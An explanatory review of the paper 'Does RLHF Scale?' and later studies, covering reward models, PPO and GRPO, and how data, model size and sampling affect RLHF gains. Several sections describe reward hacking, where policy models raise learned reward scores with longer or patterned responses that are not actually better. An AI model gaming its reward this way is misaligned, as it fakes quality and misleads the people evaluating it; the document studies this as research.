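# "Does RLHF Scale?" (Hou et al., 2024): how RLHF gains vary with data, model size and method

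## How RLHF works and how the study was set up

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) improves a language model that can already produce fluent text. A second model, the reward model, scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested how much more the method improves models with more training data, larger models and more sampled answers. The ten authors, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, trained more than 20 models of about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and posted the paper in December 2024. They found that most of the improvement came early and further increases added little. Extra computation also helped less in RLHF than in pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text.

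### What scaling meant, and why the question arose in 2024

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens. "Scaling" has a fairly exact meaning at this stage. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that enlarging the model and adding training text both bring predictable improvement, so a developer can use small experiments to forecast the results of a much larger run.

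There was less evidence about how RLHF scales. Gao and colleagues had worked out scaling laws for reward models in 2023, but in a synthetic setting. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a detailed study of RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter model, listed the effects of model size and data scale among the topics it had not yet investigated.

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each question. On AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. These figures do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since o1 also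 used far more computation on every answer. The smooth rise also appeared on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the computation. OpenAI did not disclose how it achieved these gains. Hou and colleagues wanted to know whether existing RLHF techniques could deliver similar gains given more data and computation, or whether the field needed a different algorithm.

### The three stages of training

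*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), from OpenAI, gave RLHF its classic form. The method starts with a pretrained model, which only continues text. If a prompt asks for the capital of France, for example, the model may continue with more questions about capitals (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model on prompts paired with good answers. The later stages of RLHF start from the resulting SFT model.

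The second stage produces the reward model. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and say which is better, and a language model with a modified final layer learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Its training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R_\psi(x,y_c) - R_\psi(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the preferred response, $y_r$ the rejected one, $R_\psi$ the score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The squeezed gap serves as the predicted probability that an annotator prefers $y_c$. With equal scores that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A gap of 2 in the right direction gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13; the same gap in the wrong direction costs 2.13. Only the gap counts. Adding 10 to every score would leave the loss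 unchanged, so a score from this kind of training means nothing on its own.

In the third stage the language model, now the policy model, samples responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\psi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

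The first term is the average reward of the policy model $\pi_\theta$. The second is the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy model's distribution of responses has moved from that of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The penalty is zero when the two distributions are the same, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates what people want, and it was trained on responses that resemble the SFT model's. On responses less like these, its scores become less reliable, and the policy model can raise them without improving its responses, which is known as reward hacking.

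### PPO and GRPO

Large steps towards higher reward tend to wreck the policy model, so most RLHF work limits the size of each step. The standard device comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, whose method goes by the initials PPO. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\right]$$

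The average runs over the tokens of the sampled responses, and $t$ marks a token's position. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability, given all the text before it, divided by the probability it had when the policy model generated the response. The advantage $A_t$ says how much better or worse than expected that choice turned out. Take $\varepsilon = 0.2$. If the advantage is positive, the objective favours making the token more likely until it is 1.2 times as likely as before, and then goes flat. If the advantage is negative, it goes flat once the ratio has dropped below 0.8. On seven simulated robotics tasks, where a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. (In the version that Hou and colleagues print, the advantage has slipped inside the clip function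 as one of its arguments. This is evidently a misprint for the formula above.)

The two algorithms in the study differ in how they estimate the expected reward against which a response is judged. PPO trains an additional model, the critic, to predict the reward to come from each point in a response. This takes a lot of memory. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that must be held in memory together, namely the policy, reference, reward and critic models. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has no critic. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Every token in a response then receives the same advantage, whereas PPO's estimate varies from token to token. PPO also usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward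 before computing advantages, while GRPO keeps it as a separate term in the objective.

### How the study scored responses

Hou and colleagues departed from the textbook recipe in a few places. They trained a single reward model on two kinds of data. For chat it learned from preference pairs, with the loss given earlier. For mathematics and programming, where a response is right or wrong, it learned to classify, and the combined loss was

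$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,l \log p + (1-l)\log(1-p)\,\right] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$$

with $l = 1$ for a correct response, $l = 0$ for an incorrect one, and $p$ the reward model's output read as a probability of being correct. They cite earlier work that found classification more effective than ranking for such tasks. The added term also does something that ranking cannot: it ties the score to a fixed scale, on which a correct solution should come out near 1 whatever the alternatives look like. In all the policy training the reward model was an outcome reward model, meaning that its labels covered whole responses and not the separate steps of a solution.

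Hou and colleagues normalised the reward scores before using them to train the policy. The policy model produced several responses to each prompt, and they subtracted the mean score of that set from each score and divided by the standard deviation. If four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1 and the deviations are 1, 0, 0 and −1. The squared deviations average 0.5, so the standard deviation is about 0.71 and the normalised rewards are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the best response more likely and the worst less likely, while the middle two have no effect in either direction. GRPO uses the same calculation for its advantages, but the study applied it under PPO as well.

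Normalising discards the size of the differences. Scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 would produce the same four rewards, even though the reward model scored the responses almost equally, so noise in its scores can count as much as a real difference in quality. Lambert points out a related bias, which is that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the rewards on prompts where nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong. If one response in eight is correct, scored 1 against 0 for the rest, its normalised reward is about 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct response if four are correct. It is debatable whether this is a fault, since a rare success on a hard problem may be the most useful thing to learn from. With one response per prompt, which the study also tested, the score equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The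 paper does not explain what the study used instead.

Finally, Hou and colleagues multiplied negative rewards by a constant $\alpha$ below 1. They had found training without a critic less stable than PPO, and they suspected that pushing the model strongly away from bad responses was making its output erratic. They don't give a value for $\alpha$. If it were 0.5, the rewards in the example would become 1.41, 0, 0 and −0.71, and the positive reward would influence the policy model more than the negative one. They report that this change made training more stable, and their comparison of PPO with GRPO uses a version of GRPO modified in this way.

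### Models, data and tests

Most of the experiments used GLM4-9B, an openly available model with 9 billion parameters. Hou and colleagues first trained it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then used the resulting model as the starting point for both the reward model and the policy model. They give only approximate sizes for the larger models, 32 and 200 billion parameters.

The training data was roughly 40% general chat, 30% mathematics and 30% code. It came from public collections such as MATH, Numina-Math and ShareGPT, along with Chinese school mathematics, programming-contest problems and chat data that the team had gathered itself. GLM models of several sizes wrote the responses used to train the reward model. In policy training, each round collected 1,024 × M responses, where M is the number of responses per prompt, and made one update for every 128 × M responses. Each round therefore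 made eight updates regardless of M, and a higher M meant that each update used more responses.

Six benchmarks supply most of the evidence. The scores below are those of the 9B SFT model, before any reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | What it tests | SFT model's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 48.2 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 85.3 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 27.8 |
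| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems, chosen to postdate models' training data | 21.0 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge across 57 subjects | 71.4 |
| AlignBench | Open-ended requests in Chinese | Charted only |

The starting scores affect how to read any gain. GPQA questions have four options, so 27.8% is barely better than the 25% expected from guessing, while 85.3% on GSM8K leaves limited room to improve. OpenAI had already said that MATH and GSM8K no longer separated the leading models, but a 9B model that got half of the MATH problems wrong could still improve a lot.

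Hou and colleagues tested policy models with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token and so gives one fixed answer. They tested reward models with Best-of-N, which samples N responses to a question, selects the one the reward model scores highest, and measures the quality of that response. Because this involves no policy training, the result shows how well the reward model can identify a good response among the N. Best-of-N requires generating N responses to every question, whereas reinforcement learning tries to train the policy model to achieve the same improvement with a single response. The gap between the two results therefore indicates how much of the reward model's ability to judge responses is not transferred to the policy model in training.

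Human judgement plays a smaller part in Hou and colleagues' study than the name RLHF suggests. About 60% of the data is mathematics and code, where the reward model's labels record whether a response is correct. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations, ranked outputs and judged the finished models. Lambert distinguishes RLHF from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer directly. Hou and colleagues' study falls between the two, because its labels come largely from checkable answers but the policy model receives only a learned model's estimate of them. AlignBench is the study's only test of general preference alignment, and Hou and colleagues removed its mathematics and Chinese reasoning questions to keep it focused on that.

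The measured gains from RLHF could depend heavily on the choice of measure. Ouyang and colleagues found that human judges preferred their largest RLHF-trained model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, yet RLHF had lowered its scores on several public benchmarks. RLHF can therefore improve benchmark accuracy only slightly while making people much more likely to prefer a model's answers. "Does RLHF Scale?" provides little evidence about human preferences.

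## How the reward model's data, labels and size affect results

The policy model learns which responses are good only from the reward model, so errors in the reward model limit what policy training can achieve. Hou and colleagues tried giving the reward model more data, labels for the individual steps of a solution, and more parameters. They trained policy models only when testing the effect of size, and used Best-of-N to test data and step labels.

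### More questions or more solutions

The data experiment used about 11,000 mathematics questions from an earlier OpenAI study. In one series, Hou and colleagues kept all the questions and sampled 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions to each. In another, they kept 40 solutions per question and increased the number of questions from an eighth of the set to the whole. This allows comparisons at equal size, since 1,375 questions with 40 solutions each and 11,000 questions with 5 each both make 55,000 labelled solutions. The chat version of GLM4-9B then answered MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and each reward model picked one of 4 or 64 responses to each problem.

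More questions and more solutions both helped. At equal size, the reward models trained on more questions always did better, and their lead was wider with 64 responses to choose from. Hou and colleagues give these results only as a chart.

They don't explain the advantage of new questions, but solutions to the same question probably repeat one another. Forty samples from similar models tend to follow a few approaches and make the same mistakes. A reward model can also reduce its loss by memorising the right answer to each training question, which is useless on a new one. Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of redundancy: if $n$ observations come in groups of $m$, and members of a group have correlation $\rho$, the sample is worth about

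$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. With $\rho = 0.5$, 55,000 solutions in groups of 5 are worth about 18,300, and in groups of 40 only about 2,700. The correlation here is invented, and the formula concerns estimates of an average, so only the direction carries over to reward models.

The lead is probably wider at 64 responses because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that look right, and picking the highest score favours them. *SWE-Lego* (2026) describes the same pattern for verifiers, which are reward models that judge whether a software fix works. With 16 candidate fixes, a verifier trained on 18,000 attempts reached 49.6% and one trained on 6,000 reached 47.6%, and the gap grew with the number of candidates.

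Hou and colleagues call the improvement from adding questions "nearly linear". If the number of questions doubled from one setting to the next, as the number of solutions did, a straight line across the settings means an equal gain for each doubling, so each further gain requires twice as many new questions as the last. New questions are also harder to obtain than new solutions, because someone has to write each question and its answer must be known, whereas solutions take only computation to produce and check.

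Evidence from preference data partly supports this. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), reward models learned more from comparing responses to different prompts than from the usual comparisons within one prompt, especially when the responses to one prompt were similar. By contrast, *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) found that, for the same number of annotations, ranking more responses per prompt helped more than adding prompts. But that study fine-tuned the language model directly on the ranked responses. A longer ranking is more likely to contain an excellent response to imitate, whereas a reward model has to score responses to prompts outside its training data.

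New questions also need not cover new topics. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on votes from internet forums. A 7B model trained only on the mathematics board of StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, scored 83.3 on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Training on the whole site gave 84.4, and training on Reddit gave 77.0, so the source of the data mattered more than its range of topics. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that a reward model trained on nearly all the popular open preference datasets combined did not beat one trained on a curated mixture. Hou and colleagues ran their data experiment only on mathematics, where a known answer determines each label, so their near-linear trend may not hold for chat.

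### Labels for individual steps

An outcome reward model is trained on only one label per solution, so a proof with nine correct steps and an error in the tenth gets the same label as a proof that is wrong throughout. A process reward model is also trained on a label for each step, so it can learn where a solution went wrong.

People can mark the steps, but at great expense, so Hou and colleagues used an automatic method. To label step $t$, a language model takes the question and the solution up to that step and completes it $K$ times. A program then compares each completion's final answer $a_k$ with the known answer $a^*$, and the label is the share that match:

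$$\hat{y}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left(a_k = a^*\right)$$

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) contrasts this soft label with a hard one, which is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. Suppose six of eight completions succeed after step 1, five of eight after step 2 and none of eight after step 3. The soft labels are 0.75, 0.63 and 0. The hard labels are 1, 1 and 0, so the mistake is probably in step 3.

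Labelling every step of a 16-step solution this way takes 128 completions. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a shortcut from earlier work, a binary search for the first wrong step. The search tests a step in the middle, discards half of the solution, and repeats. For 16 steps, it tests about four of them with 32 completions. All steps before the first error then count as correct and all later ones as incorrect.

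These labels measure whether a model can still reach the right answer, which can differ from whether the step is right. A model may notice an earlier mistake and repair it, or reach the answer by luck. If each completion has a 10% chance of recovering from a wrong step, the hard rule with eight completions will mark that step correct 57% of the time. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that automatic step labels can still be worse than those from people or from language models acting as judges. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) flipped some of the step labels in a dataset and found that a process reward model trained to output scores was highly sensitive to the noise.

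Hou and colleagues had step labels only for mathematics. For code and chat, they trained the process reward model on whole-response labels, as they did the outcome reward model. On MATH-500, the process reward model did better than the outcome reward model in Best-of-64 at both 9B and 32B. It also generally did better on mathematics responses from Meta's Llama3-8B-Instruct, which is not a GLM model. This is encouraging because a reward model must keep scoring well as the policy model's responses change during training.

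The advantage did not carry over reliably to subjects without step labels. At 9B, the process reward model was better on LiveCodeBench and worse on GPQA; at 32B, the opposite was true. This reversal could easily be chance. With the 9B process reward model, sampling more responses to GPQA questions hardly helped and sometimes hurt.

For this reason Hou and colleagues never used a process reward model in policy training, so their evidence for step labels comes only from picking among finished responses. It remains unknown whether such labels would have made their RLHF scale better. They recommend step labels for every target task but say they found no effective way to produce them across tasks. The survey describes later work on this problem, including process rewards for other subjects and a method called PRIME, which derives step rewards from whole-response labels and keeps updating the reward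 model on the policy model's own responses.

### From a 9B to a 32B reward model

To test the effect of reward model size, Hou and colleagues trained 9B and 32B reward models on the same data and used each to train the 9B policy model. The table gives the resulting scores in percent.

| Responses per prompt | Reward model | Algorithm | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
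| – | – | None (SFT model) | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 4 | 9B | PPO | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 4 | 9B | GRPO | 51.5 | 31.1 | 21.0 | 86.1 | 70.3 | 52.0 |
| 4 | 32B | PPO | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 4 | 32B | GRPO | 52.8 | 32.3 | 24.3 | 86.9 | 72.0 | 53.6 |
| 16 | 9B | PPO | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 16 | 9B | GRPO | 52.6 | 31.7 | 22.8 | 86.1 | 72.2 | 53.1 |
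| 16 | 32B | PPO | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |
| 16 | 32B | GRPO | 52.7 | 33.9 | 24.5 | 87.0 | 71.4 | 53.9 |

With PPO, increasing the reward model's size from 9B to 32B raised the average score from 52.3 to 53.5 at 4 responses per prompt, and from 53.0 to 53.6 at 16. With GRPO, the average rose from 52.0 to 53.6 and from 53.1 to 53.9. These changes are small, but they are a sizeable part of the total gain from RLHF, which under PPO with 4 responses was 1.6 points with the 9B reward model and 2.8 with the 32B one. Under both algorithms, the larger reward model improved the average half as much at 16 responses per prompt as at 4.

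The average also includes MMLU, which hides part of the effect. On the four reasoning benchmarks alone, the larger reward model added between 1.1 and 1.7 points and was ahead in all 16 comparisons, so luck on a particular benchmark probably doesn't explain the gain. But every row of the table uses the same two reward models, so the results show only that one 32B reward model was better than one 9B reward model. Another pair might differ by more or less.

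On MMLU, the larger reward model did worse in three of the four comparisons. With PPO and 16 responses per prompt, the policy model trained with it scored 69.4%, two points below the SFT model. Hou and colleagues call this an alignment tax, a loss of general ability that can accompany RLHF, and note that MMLU scores depend heavily on pretraining. The smaller reward model also did clearly better on AlignBench, which tests general preferences. The researchers suspect, without having tested it, that larger reward models overfit the noise that inconsistent annotators introduce into preference data.

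### Later comparisons of reward-model size

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, used PPO to train four policy models against several reward models. These included a smaller and a larger model from each of two conventional families, InternLM2-Reward and Skywork-Reward, as well as the authors' own family, POLAR. The scores are averages over 20 benchmarks.

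| Policy model | Before RLHF | InternLM2-Reward, 7B → 20B | Skywork-Reward, 8B → 27B | POLAR, 1.8B → 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 57.82 → 58.09 | 57.92 → 58.34 | 62.60 → 63.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.36 | 48.06 → 47.70 | 49.22 → 49.44 | 52.71 → 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 54.95 → 56.15 | 57.04 → 57.84 | 60.35 → 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 64.29 → 65.25 | 66.08 → 66.64 | 68.55 → 70.47 |

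Roughly tripling the size of a conventional reward model added half a point on average, which fits the modest effect that Hou and colleagues measured. POLAR's much better scores come from a different way of training. A POLAR model is first pre-trained to detect whether two responses came from the same language model. During RLHF, it then scores a response by comparing it with a good reference answer, which the conventional reward models did not have. Dou and colleagues separated these factors using InternLM3-8B as the policy model. The policy model averaged 57.60 with a 1.8B reward model that lacked both the pre-training and the reference answers, 59.45 with the reference answers added, and 62.60 with both. Enlarging the plain reward model to 7B raised the average only to 59.73.

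The reward model's size sometimes has a larger effect. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) trained a 7B model to answer questions about images, using general-purpose language models from 7B to 72B to supply the reward. Average accuracy on V*, a test of finding details in images, rose from 69.1% before training to 80.1% with the 7B judge, 85.9% with 14B, 88.0% with 32B and 90.1% with 72B. Here, too, the first doubling helped most. The benefit of a larger reward model may also depend on which model's responses it is judging. In *SWE-Lego*, a 30B verifier was no better than an 8B one at choosing among an 8B model's software fixes, but it was better at choosing among a 32B model's.

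### Do larger reward models learn human preferences better?

WorldPM is directly relevant to the guess about noisy preferences. Wang, Lin and colleagues, of Alibaba and Fudan University, trained models with 1.5B to 72B parameters on up to 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. They then measured loss on other test sets. On responses with planted flaws, loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On questions with a known answer, the 72B model kept improving as data increased, but the 1.5B model did not improve. On subjective preferences, more data did not help at any size, and the 72B model did about as well as the 7B one.

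They attribute part of this to style. Early in training, a model got 82% of pairs right when the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. The 57% figure rose with more training, as the model stopped relying on length as a sign of quality. A judge that favors long answers will then disagree with the model more often, even if the model has become better at judging content. When Wang, Lin and colleagues statistically corrected for length and formatting, the 72B model did beat the 7B model on most of the subjective tests.

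This suggests a different reason for the AlignBench result. Larger reward models may be less influenced by style, and so score lower on a test that favors it even if they judge responses better. Overfitting to noise, by contrast, would make them worse at judging responses. Style can't be the full explanation, though, because more training data still brought no improvement after the correction, and the correction barely changed the results on labels from trained experts. The notes published with *WorldPM 72B* suggest that a subjective score averages many qualities, some of which improve with scale while others get worse.

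Size did help when Wang, Lin and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on 800,000 existing preference pairs, without the forum data. With the correction for style, going from 7B to 72B raised agreement with human choices from 66.2% to 68.1%, and accuracy at recognising correct answers to MMLU-Pro questions from 68.0% to 79.0%. A larger reward model seems to improve mainly at recognising what is true.

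In Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* report, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B on 82,000 preference pairs and used each to train the same 7B policy model. The 72B reward model gave the best results on ArenaHard, which uses a language model to judge responses to open-ended requests, after they controlled for style. With the 7B reward model, much of the apparent improvement came from longer responses, a form of reward hacking. The 72B reward model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on the 2025 AIME exam than the 7B one, but the choice of reward model changed code results by less than 1%.

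The Nvidia team found that a larger reward model helped most on chat, where Hou and colleagues had found that it hurt. The Nvidia team controlled for style and used only preference data, much of it carefully annotated, which could account for the difference. They also removed mathematics and programming questions from RLHF, because for those subjects they trusted a learned reward model less than a program that checks the answer. In an early run, leaving the mathematics questions in had lowered the AIME exam score by 2%. Mathematics and programming made up most of Hou and colleagues' data.

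The reward model's size also affected training stability. With the 7B reward model, the Nvidia team needed a KL penalty, limits on extreme rewards and a change to the loss to extend stable training from 350 steps to 950. With the 72B reward model, training was stable without these measures. RLHF with the 72B reward model raised the team's own 8B model from 70.0 to 90.1 on ArenaHard and from 56.7% to 67.2% on LiveCodeBench, far larger gains than Hou and colleagues obtained. The Nvidia team attributes the gains to a reduction in long, repetitive reasoning, which was common in the starting model.

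### Judge size and accuracy in creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied reward models for short stories, whose quality no program can check. Their reward models are judges that read two stories and write which is better. They trained a 32B judge, called Gold, on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes as labels. On held-out pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. They then used Gold to label story pairs for training smaller judges of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B.

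Each size came in two versions. Answer-Only judges give a verdict at once and learn by supervised fine-tuning, while Thinking judges write out their reasoning first and learn by GRPO. To train a policy model, Raychev and colleagues had it write two stories per prompt, asked a small judge to choose, and made the chosen story more likely relative to the rejected one. Gold compared the results, and they converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess. A policy model rated $R_i$ beats one rated $R_j$ with probability

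$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons.

A 4B policy model got higher ratings with larger Answer-Only judges, even when the judge was larger than the policy model. Averaged over the five best points of each run, its rating was 1467 with a 4B judge, 1513 with an 8B judge and 1630 with a 14B judge. The 163-point difference between the 4B and 14B judges corresponds to winning 72% of comparisons. Thinking judges also improved with size, but less regularly, and the 14B judge led to a lower rating (1437) than the 8B judge (1488). A line fitted to all the runs, which also varied the policy model's size, gives a gain of 136 points per doubling of an Answer-Only judge's size and 116 per doubling of a Thinking judge's.

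More accurate judges often trained worse policy models. Thinking judges agreed with Gold more often than Answer-Only judges at every size. Yet the Answer-Only judges produced the higher-rated policy model in seven of eight matched settings, and their average lead across all eight was 107 points. One 4B Thinking judge also worked better after 250 training steps, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than after 300, when it was 82.3%. A judge that is accurate on a fixed set of human stories may still misjudge a policy model's writing once the policy model has started to exploit it. In one run with a 4B Thinking judge, the policy model's rating by its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972 while its rating by Gold fell from 803 to 501. Dou and colleagues had seen a milder form of the problem, in which their 1.8B and 7B reward models scored alike on preference tests but the 7B one trained better policy models.

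All the main ratings come from Gold, a learned model, and no people judged the stories. The smaller judges were trained to imitate Gold and belong to the same Qwen3 family, so a larger judge may simply imitate Gold better, including its faults. Stories could also get high ratings without being varied. At the peak of one Answer-Only run, 94% of them opened with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues used a different Qwen3 model to compare Answer-Only with Thinking results, Answer-Only won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. They did not use this second judge to compare judges of different sizes.

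## How responses per prompt, number of prompts and algorithm affect training

A developer who already has a reward model can use more computation to train the policy model, either by sampling more responses to each prompt or by training on more prompts. Hou and colleagues tried both, and also compared PPO with GRPO.

### More responses per prompt

Hou and colleagues trained the 9B policy model with PPO, sampling 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 responses to each prompt. Scores on most benchmarks rose with the number of responses, mainly between 1 and 4. Going from 4 to 16 raised the five-benchmark average by only 0.7 points with the 9B reward model and 0.1 with the 32B one. The 32B figure was lowered by a drop on MMLU. On the four reasoning benchmarks alone, the gains were 0.9 and 0.4 points. On AlignBench, which tests general preferences, performance fell markedly at 16 responses. Hou and colleagues recommend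 sampling about 4 or 8 responses for efficiency.

The gains from sampling more responses per prompt should flatten somewhat, because training compares each response with the average score for its prompt. The error in an average of $M$ scores is proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$, so going from 1 response to 4 removes half of the original error, and going from 4 to 16 removes only a further quarter.

But the experiment can't show that the extra responses per prompt caused the gains, because the batch size grew too. Each update used 128 responses in the single-response run and 2,048 in the 16-response run, and a larger batch averages out noise whether its responses answer many prompts or few. One could separate the two effects by comparing 128 prompts with 16 responses each against 512 prompts with 4 each, since both batches contain 2,048 responses. Hou and colleagues named the larger batch as one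 possible reason that training reward rose faster with more responses.

The learning rate and reward normalisation could also have affected the comparison. Hou and colleagues used a constant learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and mention no adjustment for batch size. Larger batches usually tolerate higher learning rates, so the 16-response run may have learned less than it could have. The study's reward normalisation doesn't work with a single response, so part of the early gain may come from normalising.

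Differences of a few tenths of a point are also hard to distinguish from chance. For a test of $n$ questions and a model with accuracy $p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy near 50% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The difference between two models tested on separate sets of 500 questions has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Testing both models on the same questions reduces this error, because many questions are easy or hard for both. Suppose one model solves 30 questions that the other misses, and misses 20 that the other solves. The difference is 2 points, and its standard error is about $\sqrt{30+20}/500$, or 1.4 points.

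Hou and colleagues don't state how many MATH problems they used to test policy models. They probably used more than 500, because each question in a set of 500 is worth 0.2 points and a single pass couldn't produce a score such as 51.5%. On the full MATH test of 5,000 problems, the standard error would be 0.7 points. It would be larger on GPQA and LiveCodeBench, which have only hundreds of questions. These standard errors exclude variation between training runs, and the study gives only one score per setting. The improvement from 1 to 4 responses per prompt is fairly credible because it appeared on most of the benchmarks, but a gain of 0.1 points is indistinguishable from no gain.

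### The gap between Best-of-N and policy training

Hou and colleagues also compared PPO trained with N responses per prompt against Best-of-N with the same reward model, averaging over the four reasoning benchmarks. Best-of-N improved substantially as N grew, and PPO fell well behind it. With 16 responses, PPO raised the average from the SFT model's 45.6% to 48.5% with the 9B reward model and 49.6% with the 32B one. Selecting from several responses with the reward model evidently gave better answers than the policy model learned to produce on its first attempt. They conclude that policy optimisation has room to improve.

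The comparison is demanding for PPO because its model gets only one attempt at each test question. Best-of-N also leaves the policy model unchanged, so the reward model keeps scoring the kind of response it was trained on.

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) measured a similar gap. RLHF did only about as well as sampling five responses from the SFT model and keeping the one a reward model scored highest.

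### More prompts and reward hacking

To test the effect of the number of prompts, Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts and tracked benchmark scores while training on them with PPO. At 1,024 prompts per round, one pass through the data takes about 195 rounds, or 1,560 updates. The reward rose steadily, but scores on most reasoning tasks, including MATH and LiveCodeBench, rose quickly at first and then barely changed. Hou and colleagues conclude that RLHF, unlike pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, does not benefit from more training data.

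The experiment tested longer training as much as more data, because the policy model was trained on the later prompts only after many updates. Training on 20,000 and on 200,000 prompts for the same number of updates would isolate the effect of the data. The growing gap between reward and benchmark scores looks like reward hacking but doesn't prove it. Much of the study's data was general chat, and better chat responses could raise the average reward without affecting MATH scores. Hou and colleagues suspected that an inaccurate reward model caused the gap, but they don't report inspecting the responses it scored highly.

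Shen and colleagues did inspect them. They had a million training prompts and added about 5 million more, mostly from open sources. The overall score on their first test set was 37.7 both with and without the new prompts. With the new prompts, performance peaked at around 3,500 training steps and then declined.

The main reward model in "Does RLHF Scale?" compares a response with a reference answer and scores it between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. On reasoning tasks, the reference is a known solution. On other tasks, a conventional reward model picks the best of several SFT responses as the reference. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which would mean the policy model usually beat the references. When the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. The problem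 was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

Shen and colleagues then kept only the lowest-scored 10% of the new prompts in each subject and added these to the original million. They also trained on programming and mathematics first, then mixed in other subjects. Together, the two changes raised the overall score by 1.1 points for both a 25B and a 150B model on the first test set, and by 1.2 and 1.4 points respectively on a harder one. Human evaluators gave the larger model 67.6, compared with 64.4 after ordinary training on the original prompts. Prompt selection alone accounted for 1.1 of the larger model's 1.4-point gain on the harder test. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts worked less well than keeping 10%.

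Low-scoring prompts are also harder for the policy model, so they might help for reasons other than resistance to reward hacking. Better evidence is that tasks kept improving for longer when their reward depended less on a learned judgement. Scores rose throughout training on tasks where a program checked the response. They rose until about step 2,800 where the reward model had a known solution for comparison, and peaked at about step 2,100 before falling where it had only an SFT response.

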